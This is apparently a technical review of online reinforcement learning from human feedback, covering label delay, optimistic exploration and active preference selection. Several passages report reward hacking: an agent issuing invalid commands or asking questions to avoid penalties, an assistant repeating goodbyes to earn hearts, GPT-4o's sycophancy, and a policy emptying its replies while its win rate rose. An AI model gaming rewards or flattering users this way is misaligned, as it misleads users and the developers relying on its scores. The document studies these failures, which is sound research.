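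The team describes two failures, both caused by gaps in the reward. At first, they discarded any attempt that contained an invalid command. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the agent would succeed at a task 20% of the time. Trying the task earns −0.6 on average, while issuing an invalid command earns 0, so training favoured invalid commands on hard tasks. The team fixed this by counting attempts with invalid commands as failures. Later, the agent began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it never wrote couldn't lower its reward. The team noticed the number of edits falling and changed the reward.

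Most products get sparser signals. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that users of Meta's AI assistant can add to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so they trained a reward model to predict hearts. They then combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests.

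Optimising for the score worked less well than using it for prediction. With the highest weight on hearts, users gave 28% more hearts, or about 28 extra per 100,000 replies, but the helpfulness score fell by 16%. Users often give a heart as they leave, so the policy learned to say goodbye more often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the assistant said goodbye at every turn. With a third of that weight, users gave 9.7% more hearts and the helpfulness score fell by 4%, without the repeated goodbyes.

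Nie and colleagues saw similar problems with thumbs-up reactions. Users tended to reward the final answer rather than a helpful clarifying question, or to react at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. The researchers therefore used these reactions only to help select training examples, not for RL. Written replies contain more detail, but a single reply may not be a reliable basis for a lasting change to the model, as *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out.

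The best-known failure was an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

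GPT-4o had received five major updates in about a year, so the loop was slow, and each round included a great deal of testing. The offline tests and a live trial with a small number of users both looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the update. The live trial was unlikely to reveal sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as the new reward.

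According to OpenAI's early assessment, several changes in the GPT‑4o update together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. The problem can't be attributed to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data alone, since the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure, which slows the cycle of collecting feedback and updating the model.

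### Delay, drifting raters and long runs

While the developer waits for labels, training either stops or continues with a reward model that no longer fits the policy. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect waits of several hours as agents take on longer tasks. Users will then judge complete results, so labels will be fewer but clearer.

Old data can make training less effective even when the reward model is current. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model on two sets of conversation openings, one from the latest version's traffic and one from that of earlier versions. A measure of engagement among active users was 10.6% higher with the newer set. Each opening includes text that a model wrote, so openings from an old version put the policy in situations it no longer creates.

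Raters may also change their standards. Someone who has seen a thousand good images may give a six to an image they would have given an eight in the first round, and a reward model trained on both rounds of ratings would wrongly score the later images lower. Comparing images within a round avoids this problem, but it doesn't establish how the rewards in one round relate to those in another. If the first round compares only A with B and the second only C with D, the labels don't show whether C is better than B. Including some pairs that mix old and new outputs provides that link, and having people relabel a fixed set of old pairs in every round shows whether their standards have changed. HERO has a similar problem, because its reward measures similarity to the best image in the current batch, and that image changes every round.

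Nie and colleagues could pool their batches without conflict, which they credit to stable annotation guidelines. They also found that reward models trained on one annotator's choice per pair did as well as those trained only on pairs where three annotators agreed. Single choices were too noisy for testing, however. Training raised the same reward model's measured accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2% on single choices, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on unanimous pairs. A small test set with several labels per pair is therefore worth its cost, even if each training pair gets only one.

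Long runs can also collapse. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online algorithms improved for some number of batches and then got sharply worse. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but reduced performance. For each pair, their policy update weights one response by p − ½ and the other by ½ − p, where p is the reward model's probability that the first one wins. With p = 0.7, the weights are +0.2 and −0.2. Their remedy for the collapse, the "affirmative nudge", adds a small constant to both weights, so a constant of 0.05 gives +0.25 and −0.15. This plausibly helps because pushing a response down can move probability to unsampled outputs, and the nudge keeps more of it on responses the reward model has scored.

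Restarting from the original supervised model in every round is another safeguard. Wolf and colleagues found it robust, whereas policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. However, each round then has to repeat the earlier training.

Even with new labels in every round, a single round can optimize the reward model too far. According to the reward model, the twelfth version of Meta's character model beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time on user conversations but only 43.7% on internal ones. In the live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a gap like this as a warning and keep the predicted win rate below 65%. They based this threshold largely on that one failure, and other products would have to find their own.

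## Optimistic exploration under a limited label budget

Labelling samples from the current policy works only if the policy produces the outputs that matter. Suppose one in 10,000 proteins from a base model has the property a laboratory is looking for. If the laboratory labels 2,000 ordinary samples, there is an 82% chance that none has it. In that case, the reward model learns nothing about the property, and fine-tuning does not favour proteins that have it.

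When a reward model overrates a rare output, the policy produces more of it, and new labels then correct the error. If the model underrates the output, the policy rarely produces it, so the labels that would correct the error may never arrive. In the toy case, suppose C's true reward is 1 but the reward model predicts 0.2. At α = 0.25, the policy produces C 4% of the time, so a batch of 20 outputs has a more than 40% chance of containing no C.

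Optimism adds the uncertainty bound to the predicted reward, whereas pessimism subtracts it. An output then scores well if its predicted reward is high or if the labels don't rule out a high reward. With the earlier bounds of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.8, the underrated C gets an optimistic reward of 1.0. Its probability rises from 4% to 43%, so the next 20 labels include about nine Cs.

If the reward model predicts 1 for C, as it did earlier, the optimistic rewards are 0.05, 0.6 and 1.8, and about 95% of samples are Cs. If C's true reward is 0.2, this policy has a mean reward of 0.21, compared with 0.28 without the bonus. But 19 of the next 20 labels go to C, which lowers its bound from 0.8 to 0.18. If the refitted model then predicts 0.2, C's optimistic reward is 0.38 and its probability drops to 6%. If the labels instead confirm a reward of 1, its probability falls only to 61%. The bonus helps only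 if more labels are coming, so a developer who has used up the label budget would do better to train the final policy without it.

### SEIKO step by step

Uehara and colleagues built this idea into SEIKO, an algorithm for diffusion models. In each round, the current policy generates a batch of outputs, and the laboratory or the raters label them. The developer then refits the reward model r̂ and the uncertainty bound ĝ on all the labels collected so far. Finally, the policy trains to maximise

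E[r̂(x) + ĝ(x)] − α KL(p‖base) − β KL(p‖previous),

where "previous" is the policy that generated the batch. This last step needs no new labels, because a program can compute r̂ + ĝ and its gradient for any output. The policy usually trains by reward backpropagation.

Like BRAID, SEIKO computes its bounds either from the features of the labelled outputs or from a bootstrap. SEIKO's bootstrap version takes the highest of the networks' predictions, whereas BRAID's takes the lowest.

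With two KL penalties, the best policy is

p(x) ∝ base(x)^(α/(α+β)) · previous(x)^(β/(α+β)) · exp((r̂(x) + ĝ(x))/(α+β)).

An output with zero probability under the base model still has zero probability under the fine-tuned policy. This protection matters more here than it did with a fixed archive, because optimism gives a large bonus to scrambled sequences such as D, which are unlike anything in the labelled data. Only the penalty for moving away from the base model keeps the policy from wasting labels on them.

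The penalty for moving away from the previous policy limits how far the policy can move in one round. If the predictions and bounds stopped changing, repeated rounds with a constant β would still converge to base(x) exp((r̂(x) + ĝ(x))/α), normalised. The policy therefore can't drift without limit, whereas it could when the previous policy was the only reference.

For their theorem, Uehara and colleagues set β to (i − 1)α in round i. With this choice, the formula gives a policy in round i that is the KL-penalised solution for the average of all the optimistic rewards so far. Averaging reduces the influence of one badly fitted reward model, but it also makes the policy slower to abandon mistakes. In the toy case, C's optimistic reward was 1.8 in the first round and 0.38 in the second, for an average of 1.09. After the second round, the policy would still produce C 52% of the time, compared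 with 6% without averaging.

### The regret bound

Let J be the true KL-penalised objective, π any competing policy, and pᵢ the policy after round i. If the uncertainty bounds hold for every output the base model can produce, Uehara and colleagues prove that

J(π) − (average of J(pᵢ) over K rounds) ≤ (2/K) Σ E_pᵢ[ĝᵢ(x)].

The argument is easiest to follow without the penalty towards the previous policy. Write L for the objective with r̂ + ĝ as the reward. Since r̂ + ĝ is never below the true reward and never more than 2ĝ above it,

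J(π) ≤ L(π) ≤ L(pᵢ) ≤ J(pᵢ) + 2E_pᵢ[ĝᵢ(x)].

The middle step holds because pᵢ maximises L. The other penalty adds terms to each round, which cancel when summed because β grows.

BRAID's regret depended on the uncertainty about the competitor's outputs, which a fixed archive might never cover. SEIKO's depends on the uncertainty about the outputs its own policy produces, and the next labels go to exactly those outputs. Either the policy's outputs are already well understood, in which case the regret is small, or the next batch makes them better understood. In the toy case, if C is worth 1, the right-hand side for a single round falls from about 1.5 to 0.29 after 20 labels. (This again leaves out the averaging over rounds.)

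When the true reward is a linear function of d features and each round adds one label, the bound after K rounds scales as d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many labels, as does keeping it constant when the number of features doubles. For Gaussian processes and neural networks, an "effective dimension" replaces d.

We can infer little about any particular experiment from these rates. With 200 features and 2,000 labels, d/√K is 4.5, which is larger than the entire reward range of 0 to 1 assumed in the theory. The guarantee also covers the average policy over the run, so the final policy could be worse than the bound.

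### What the tests measured

Uehara and colleagues tested SEIKO on proteins, molecules and images. The protein task was to make green fluorescent protein, a chain of 237 amino acids, brighter, using four rounds of 500 labels. The molecules had to score well on a standard measure of drug-likeness, using four rounds of 2,500 labels. The images had to score well on the LAION aesthetic score, using four rounds that grew from 1,024 labels to 8,192. Every method had the same total label budget.

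| Method | Proteins (2,000 labels) | Molecules (10,000) | Images (15,360) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 3.66 | 0.82 | 7.22 |
| Guidance | 3.62 | 0.73 | 5.78 |
| Online PPO | 3.63 | 0.76 | 6.13 |
| Greedy | 3.62 | 0.72 | 6.24 |
| SEIKO, feature-based bound | 3.84 | 0.86 | 8.17 |
| SEIKO, bootstrap | 3.87 | 0.88 | 7.77 |

The fixed reward model was trained on labels for the base model's samples, all collected at the start, and the policy was then trained against it. Guidance used the same kind of labels to steer the base model during sampling, without changing its parameters. The greedy version collected labels over several rounds, but without the bonus or the penalty for moving away from the previous policy.

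On molecules and images, online PPO did clearly worse than training against the fixed reward model, even though it could label its latest outputs throughout training. On proteins, the difference was within the variation between runs. PPO used the labels directly in its policy updates, so on images its label budget allowed only 60 epochs of 256 samples. The policy trained against the fixed reward model could keep learning from unlabelled samples, so being able to reuse labels was more valuable than access to new ones.

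The greedy results complicate the case for optimism. Greedy also refitted its reward model after every round, but it did worse than the fixed reward model on all three tasks, possibly because the first round fits the reward model to few labels and a policy that overoptimises against it may not recover. Wolf and colleagues saw such failures with language models. The penalty for moving away from the previous policy should help prevent this, but SEIKO had both the penalty and the optimistic bonus, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

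The listed settings suggest that the bonus contributed little in the feature-based version. The paper's formula caps the bonus at a constant, which was set to 0.01 for images and 0.002 for proteins. If the experiments followed that formula, the bonus added at most 0.01 to any image's reward, while this version beat greedy by 1.93 points. The extra KL penalty would then be the more likely cause of the improvement. The bootstrap version has no such cap, so its bonus could have mattered more.

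All three "true" rewards were trained predictors used in place of laboratory measurements and human ratings. This makes repeated experiments practical, but it may overstate how well an optimistic method performs, because such a method deliberately generates unfamiliar outputs, on which these predictors are least reliable. For example, laboratory tests might show that some of the proteins with the highest predicted brightness don't fluoresce at all.

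### A retest with the same image labels

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, repeated the image experiment with the same 15,360 labels in the same four rounds. They also checked whether the images still matched their prompts, using ImageReward, and whether they differed from one another, using the average dissimilarity between pairs of images. The table compares SEIKO with their own method, SQDF, and gives the average dissimilarity in the last column.

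| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO, feature-based bound | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.32 |
| SEIKO, bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SQDF, feature-based bound | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| SQDF, bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

SEIKO again beat PPO on the aesthetic score, although the feature-based version's lead shrank from 2.04 points to 0.86. Its images no longer matched their prompts well and had become similar to one another. More labels of the same kind wouldn't have corrected the mismatch, because the aesthetic predictor doesn't use the prompt.

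SQDF uses SEIKO's bonuses but trains the policy differently between rounds. It takes a noisy image from a buffer of earlier samples and uses the policy to denoise it by one step. A consistency model, a network that can map a noisy image directly to a finished one, then predicts the finished image. The reward model's score for this prediction serves as an estimate of the soft value, so the gradient only has to pass back through the prediction to that single step, rather than through the whole denoising chain.

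SQDF also multiplies the reward at step t by 0.9^(t−1), while the KL penalty keeps its full weight. The reward has full weight at the last denoising step (t = 1) but a weight of only 0.006 at the first of 50, so the first step stays close to the base model. Since the early steps largely determine what an image shows, this discount probably helps preserve the match with the prompt. In a separate experiment with a known reward, Kang and colleagues found that removing the discount reduced both prompt-matching and diversity.

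Kang and colleagues report only one KL setting per method in the table above. The coefficients were 0.01 for SEIKO and 1 for SQDF, but SEIKO adds up the penalty over the whole chain, whereas SQDF applies it to one step at a time. Elsewhere in the paper, they equate an SQDF coefficient of 2 with one of 0.04 for a method that adds up the penalty. By that conversion, SEIKO's penalty was about half as strong as SQDF's, and a stronger one might have kept more of its images on topic. The retest also doesn't show how much optimism helps, because it includes no version of SEIKO or SQDF without the bonus.

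### Optimism when the labels are choices

For language models, estimating an uncertainty bound for every response is expensive and often unreliable. Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO) and a related method called SELM avoid this by building optimism into the fit of the reward model. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, describe the shared idea. In this report's notation, VPO chooses the reward function r that maximises

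Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + w[α log Z − E_cal[r(x)]].

The sum is the usual Bradley–Terry log-likelihood, and w sets the size of the bonus. The term α log Z is the value of the best KL-penalised policy if r were the true reward. Among reward functions that fit the choices about equally well, the bonus favours the one for which this value is highest. Adding a constant to every reward would increase α log Z without changing the fit. Subtracting the average reward under a fixed "calibration" policy cancels this increase.

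Suppose labellers have compared only A and B, and the base model is the calibration policy. C's reward has no effect on the likelihood, so the bonus alone determines that reward, and the bonus is greatest when the reward is at the top of its allowed range. The policy then produces many Cs, and the next comparisons include them.

Li and Yan report that the regret bounds in existing theorems for these methods grow only as the square root of the number of comparisons, but are weakened by factors exponential in quantities such as r_max/α, where r_max is the largest possible reward and α is the KL coefficient. They note that InstructGPT's best KL coefficients were about 0.01 to 0.02. With α = 0.02 and rewards between 0 and 1, exp(r_max/α) is about 5 × 10²¹.

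Li and Yan show that such a factor can reflect a real problem, not just a loose proof. In their first example, the base model is equally likely to produce each of three responses, one good (reward 1) and two bad (reward 0). VPO draws both responses in each pair from the current policy, so the first pair contains only bad responses with probability 4/9. If this happens and the calibration policy mostly produces the good response, the bonus is largest when the reward model gives the good response a reward of zero and a bad one the maximum, and no label contradicts these rewards. The policy then almost stops producing the good response, and the next pair again contains only bad responses. With r_max/α = 10, there is at least a 16% chance that VPO stays stuck for about 11,000 comparisons.

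The bonus in this example depends on uncertainty about the gap between the bad responses and the good one, but the labels measure only the gap between the two bad ones. An obvious remedy is to compare each response from the current policy with one from the calibration policy. Li and Yan treat XPO and SELM as versions of this scheme that use the base model for calibration. This scheme has a different problem when the base model is much worse than the current policy.

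### Why very unequal comparisons reveal little

Suppose the base model nearly always gives a response with reward 0, while the current policy has found two better responses, with rewards 10 and 8. The first beats the base model's response 99.995% of the time, and the second beats it 99.97% of the time. Both will probably win every comparison in a batch of a few hundred, so we can't tell from the labels which is better. If a labeller compared the two directly, the better one would win 88% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons would usually be enough to identify it.

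The Bradley–Terry curve is steep near a gap of zero and almost flat for large gaps. The information one choice provides about the gap is P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the better response wins. The table gives the approximate number of comparisons needed to estimate a gap with a standard error of 0.5.

| Gap in reward | Better response wins | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 |
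| 2 | 88% | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 88,000 |

For large gaps, each additional unit multiplies the number of comparisons by about 2.7, which produces a factor of exp(r_max). The factor of exp(r_max/α) in the VPO example arises separately, because a wrong reward estimate can make the policy almost never produce the response that would correct the estimate.

Li and Yan derive a second lower bound from the case of the two strong responses. If each has probability 1/κ under the base model, comparing new responses with the base model's can leave the policy short of the optimum for up to κ comparisons, or exp(r_max)/2 if that is smaller. The guaranteed shortfall is only 0.01, with probability at least 1/64, so the bound shows that failure is possible more than it predicts how ordinary runs will go.

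Their own algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and uses the latest policy for calibration. As the policy improves, the responses it is compared with also improve, so the gaps should stay small enough for labels to be informative. They prove a regret bound without exponential factors. The bound grows as n^((α+1)/(α+2)) in the number of comparisons n, with further factors that are polynomial in r_max and the number of possible outputs.

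With α = 0.02, halving the average regret takes about four times as many comparisons, much as under the usual square-root rate. With α = 1, it takes eight times as many. Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factors requires some slowdown of this kind. When the base model is a poor guide to what people prefer, the bound grows only as κ^α. For κ = 10,000 and α = 0.02, that factor is 1.2.

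However, the theorem covers only a single prompt and a fixed list of outputs, and in its setting a label on one output doesn't improve the estimate for another. There are so many possible text responses that a bound polynomial in their number is of no practical use. The main idea that carries over to language models is comparing new responses with recent ones.

### Repairing the bonus

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) raises the more basic objection that α log Z, the theoretical form of the earlier bonuses, doesn't encourage exploration at all under a KL penalty. With DPO's implicit reward, α log(p(x)/base(x)), Z is the sum of base(x) · p(x)/base(x) over all outputs x. This sum equals 1 for every policy p that assigns probability only to outputs the base model can produce, so the bonus is zero for all such policies. With some other penalties,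 such as KL divergence in the opposite direction, the bonus even pulls the policy towards the base model.

This objection applies to the formula without a calibration term. With the term that Li and Yan include, the same substitution gives a bonus of −α times the average of log(p(x)/base(x)) over the calibration policy's outputs. This bonus does favour moving probability to outputs the calibration policy rarely produces. Li and colleagues acknowledge that XPO, SELM and VPO, as implemented, fit their definition of optimism.

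Their general exploratory bonus (GEB) covers a family of such terms. The simplest one penalises the average probability that the policy gives to responses drawn from the base model. In the toy case, it penalises a percentage point of probability on A 14 times as heavily as one on C, because the base model produces A 14 times as often. In practice, they apply the bonus only to the rejected response in each pair, so that it doesn't make preferred responses less likely. The bonus needs no extra samples or uncertainty estimate.

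However, rarity under the base model is a crude measure of uncertainty, because this bonus doesn't depend on how often labellers have already judged C. SEIKO's bound for C falls with every label C receives. Li and colleagues suggest that later versions of the policy could replace the base model in this measure, but their experiments use the base model.

The comparison covered three rounds of labelling and training, with another reward model choosing between responses in place of people. The table shows how often each method's responses beat the base model's on held-out prompts, with the ordinary KL penalty.

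| Method | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated DPO, no bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

SELM, XPO and VPO each did slightly worse than plain iterated DPO on at least one of the two models. GEB was ahead by one to three points, but the paper gives no margins of error. Results were stable when the bonus was between a millionth and a hundredth of the main loss. Larger bonuses interfered with learning, and smaller ones had no effect.

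The gains were larger in an experiment where correct answers were rare. Li and colleagues took about 17,000 maths problems, removed those that Qwen2.5-7B, the model they were training, could solve within two attempts, and trained on the remaining 12,000. A verifier decided which answers were correct. The model solved 57.8% of OlympiadBench problems at least once in 16 attempts after training with DPO, and 64.6–65.8% after training with GEB. On the 2025 AIME competition, the figures were 23.2% and 28.2–29.5%. This fits the idea that a bonus helps most when ordinary sampling rarely finds good outputs, but because the experiment used a verifier, it can't show how many human labels the bonus would save.

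## Choosing the most informative comparisons to label

An optimism bonus changes what the policy generates, but a developer can also leave the policy unchanged and choose which of its outputs people compare. Sampling 16 responses to a prompt takes only computation and gives 120 possible pairs, but the budget may cover a label for just one of them. In active selection, the developer tries to pick the pair whose label will most improve the reward model or the policy.

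### Reward uncertainty and rater noise

A reward model may predict a 50% chance that one response beats another for two reasons. The responses may be equally good, in which case raters will split evenly however many answer. Or the model may have been trained on too few relevant labels to predict which is better. A new label helps much more in the second case, but the predicted probability alone doesn't distinguish it from the first.

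An ensemble of reward models can separate the two. Let P be one member's prediction that the first response wins, and P̄ the average over all members. If we code the rater's choice as 1 or 0, its variance is P̄(1 − P̄), which splits exactly into two parts:

P̄(1 − P̄) = average of P(1 − P) + variance of P across the members.

The average of P(1 − P) is the rater noise predicted by the members, which more labels will not remove. The variance of P measures how much the members disagree, and labels can reduce this disagreement. The last column of the table gives the expected information from one label about which members are right.

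| Members' predictions | Total variance | Rater noise | Disagreement | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Half 10%, half 90% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
| Half 50%, half 90% | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.15 bits |
| All 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 bits |

Suppose a rater chooses the first response in the second row. Bayes' rule weights each member by the probability it gave to that choice, so the members that predicted 90% now have nine tenths of the weight, and the variance drops from 0.16 to 0.058. The same choice in the first row would leave the weights unchanged, because every member gave it the same probability.

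Using the variance of the choice probabilities rather than of the rewards matters. If half the members predict a reward gap of 8 and half predict a gap of 12, they disagree a lot about the rewards, but they all predict that the better response wins at least 99.9% of the time. A label would almost certainly confirm this prediction and leave their disagreement about the rewards unchanged.

### An ensemble of 100 reward heads

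Asghari and colleagues use this variance in information-directed exploration, the fourth training method they compare. It differs from their online version only in how it chooses the pair to label, so the policy update still includes the affirmative nudge that prevents collapse in long runs. For each prompt, it computes the choice probability for all 120 pairs of the 16 responses under each of 100 reward heads, then sends the pair with the highest variance to be labelled. The online version picks two of the responses at random.

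Each head is a small network that turns the features computed by a shared 9-billion-parameter Gemma model into a reward. It sums the outputs of two parts, one with fixed random weights and one trained so that the sum fits the labels. On responses that resemble labelled ones, the trained part learns to compensate for the random part, so the heads predict similar rewards. It has not learned to do this on unfamiliar responses, so the predictions differ. This gives the ensemble some of the disagreement that ordinary ensembles lack when their members make the same errors. Because the heads share one large model, they add less than 5% to its parameters, but they can disagree only about differences that the shared features capture.

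In one of the paper's examples, the task is to decide whether a remark about getting water from vegetables and fruit is positive or negative. Among 16 responses, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral". A choice between the first two would show only a preference about wording. Asghari and colleagues produced this example with the initial heads, before they had learned from any labels, so it shows that the rule favours pairs whose responses have different features, but not how well the rule works once the heads have learned something about preferences.

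### A measured tenfold gain and a projected thousandfold one

The preference labels in these experiments came from a simulator rather than people. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, scored both responses, and the simulator then picked the preferred one at random according to the Bradley–Terry probability. The labels therefore contained rater noise, but of exactly the kind that the reward heads assume. The same simulator evaluated the finished policies by comparing their responses with the supervised model's on 1,000 separate prompts.

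With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed version matched offline training on 200,000. The offline baseline was reasonable because it could use the checkpoint that did best on a separate set of test prompts. But periodic and online training also did much better than offline training, so the tenfold saving combines the effects of fresh responses, frequent updates and pair selection. The information-directed version also did better than the online version, the comparison that comes closest to isolating the effect of selection. The paper plots these results as curves, however, and gives no number for the labels saved by selection alone.

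The thousandfold gain is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate of each method after n labels with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Setting two such curves equal shows that the projected saving grows as a power of n, and the power depends on the ratio of the two values of b. To go from a tenfold saving at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold one at a million, the ratio has to be about 2.2. If it were 1.8, the saving would be about 230-fold. A modest error in the fitted slopes therefore changes the projection by a large factor.

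The projection also depends on the offline curve holding up to a billion labels, 5,000 times the number collected in the experiment. Both fitted curves approach a win rate of 100%, so they can't represent a method that levels off lower. If offline training did level off lower, it might never reach the other method's win rate, in which case the saving in labels would not be finite.

Asghari and colleagues state that they don't intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results, and their prompts come from an internal Google collection. They report that earlier work on active exploration found two- to fivefold savings on a much narrower range of prompts. An independent test with human raters would establish the size of the gain better than a longer extrapolation.

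### Choosing the prompts as well

Information-directed exploration takes prompts in a fixed order and selects only the responses. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, argue that the choice of prompts matters too. Their method, APO, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the last-layer activations of a language model. A choice between two responses then depends only on z, the difference between their feature vectors. APO labels the prompt and pair with the largest value of

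√(zᵀV⁻¹z), with V = λI + the sum of zzᵀ over the pairs already labelled.

The value is high when earlier comparisons provide little information about the direction z. Labelling the pair multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + zᵀV⁻¹z, so APO's rule is a greedy form of D-optimal design, a statistical method that chooses measurements to maximize this determinant. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes several other ways to adapt D-optimal design to preference collection, including one that also models the labellers' expertise. In the version of APO that Das and colleagues tested, V depends only on features, so the labellers' answers don't affect which pairs are chosen next.

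Das and colleagues construct a case where labeling random prompts fails. Suppose there are 10,000 prompts with two responses each, and z = (1, 0) for every prompt except one odd prompt, where z = (−0.5, 0.87). Under the true weights, the first response is better by 9.2 for every prompt. A developer who labels 500 random prompts will probably miss the odd one, and the best fit to the labels then puts all the weight on the first feature. This fit is right about which response is better for 9,999 prompts, but for the odd prompt it predicts that the second response is better by 9.2. The probability of this failure is at least 90%.

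With λ = 1, APO starts with a value of 1 for every prompt. Labelling an ordinary prompt lowers the value to 0.71 for all the ordinary prompts but only to 0.94 for the odd one, so APO picks the odd prompt next. The theorem concerns the loss on the worst prompt, but the loss from choosing prompts at random averages less than 0.001 over all 10,000 prompts, which most developers would never notice. The loss would matter if the odd prompt represented a rare request where a wrong answer does serious harm.

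APO's worst-case loss provably shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of labels. The bound includes a factor of √κ, where κ is the largest value of 1/(P(1 − P)) that the assumed range of rewards allows. In the 10,000-prompt example, κ is at least 100 million, so the bound is uninformative at any realistic labeling budget, even though the selection rule works well.

The experiments saved more labels than most. On film reviews, with GPT-2 and a pool of 5,000 pairs, a reward model trained on the 5% of pairs that APO chose was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%, which is eight times as many labels. After PPO training, the policy based on APO's choice of 10% of the pairs beat the one based on a random 40% by 60 to 40. The labels came from a sentiment classifier that always preferred the more positive text, so there was no rater noise.

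In a second test, which used dialogues and a policy with 2 billion parameters, APO again won by 60 to 40, this time with the same number of labels for both methods. However, Das and colleagues had built a training pool in which 56% of pairs were nearly tied, up from 43% in the original dialogues, and they note that random choice is more likely to do badly with such a pool. The result therefore shows that APO can cope with a poor pool, but is weaker evidence about how it performs on an ordinary one.

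### Selection without a separate reward model

APO's features do not depend on the model being trained. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the gradient of DPO's implicit reward with respect to the policy's parameters as features. It selects the pair with the largest √(zᵀV⁻¹z), where z is now the difference between the pair's two gradients. A large value means that training on the pair would move the policy in a direction that earlier pairs have barely covered.

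A full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so Lin and colleagues compute it only for low-rank adapters and randomly project it down to 8,192 numbers. They also scale every gradient to the same norm, because longer answers tend to have smaller gradients and the method would otherwise favour short ones. They update V after each selection, even within a batch, so that the batch doesn't fill up with near-copies of one pair.

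In each round, the policy generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 candidate pairs, and a reward model trained on human choices labelled 50 of them. This required computing about 60 gradients for each labelled pair. On summaries and long answers to questions, ActiveDPO reached a higher average reward than random selection, APO and an earlier method for DPO by Muldrew and colleagues. Lin and colleagues report reward at a fixed number of labels, so their results don't give a reduction in labels to compare with APO's eightfold reduction or Asghari and colleagues' tenfold one. APO was also at a disadvantage because it kept its original responses, while ActiveDPO drew new ones from the latest policy.

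Lin and colleagues found that different starting models need different data. They fine-tuned the same 2-billion-parameter model on two separate sets of examples, then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that worked best for one version worked worst for the other. This supports using the policy's own gradients and suggests that pairs selected for one model may be a poor choice for its successor. Lin and colleagues also expect selection methods to perform similarly on very noisy data and to differ less with larger models.

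Belakaria and colleagues use another criterion for DPO, based on the Sharpe ratio, which in finance is an investment's average excess return divided by its variability. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, classify this approach as a risk-adjusted form of active learning.

### Where random choice did as well

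Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection in online DPO on four language models with up to 7 billion parameters in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. Their method, APL, follows Muldrew and colleagues. It first picks the prompts where the policy's responses have the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The table gives win rates against the supervised model on the harmlessness task, averaged over three runs, with random selection first and APL second. In each row, the same model labelled the pairs and judged the results.

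| Judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 85.5 / 78.5 | 85.1 / 66.4 | 68.5 / 65.1 |
| Skywork | 77.1 / 72.7 | 60.9 / 61.5 | 73.6 / 72.7 |
| Beaver | 86.3 / 87.5 | 60.2 / 60.5 | 54.9 / 75.9 |
| DeBERTa | 73.7 / 96.5 | 97.9 / 96.7 | 78.9 / 97.4 |

With the two strongest judges, APL usually did worse than random selection. It led by a large margin only in settings where some of the random runs collapsed. For Gemma with the Beaver judge, accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points on average with random selection and hardly changed with APL. In one run with this combination, responses shrank from about 200 characters to nothing, while the win rate rose above 70%. Oh and colleagues conclude that APL mainly reduces variation between runs in fragile settings, but with only three runs each, even that is uncertain.

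APL also took 20 times as long per cycle of selection and training, 181 seconds instead of 9. At an assumed $4 an hour for a graphics processor, the extra time costs about 20 cents per cycle, which is a lot compared with the price of an automatic judgement but little compared with the price of an expert's.

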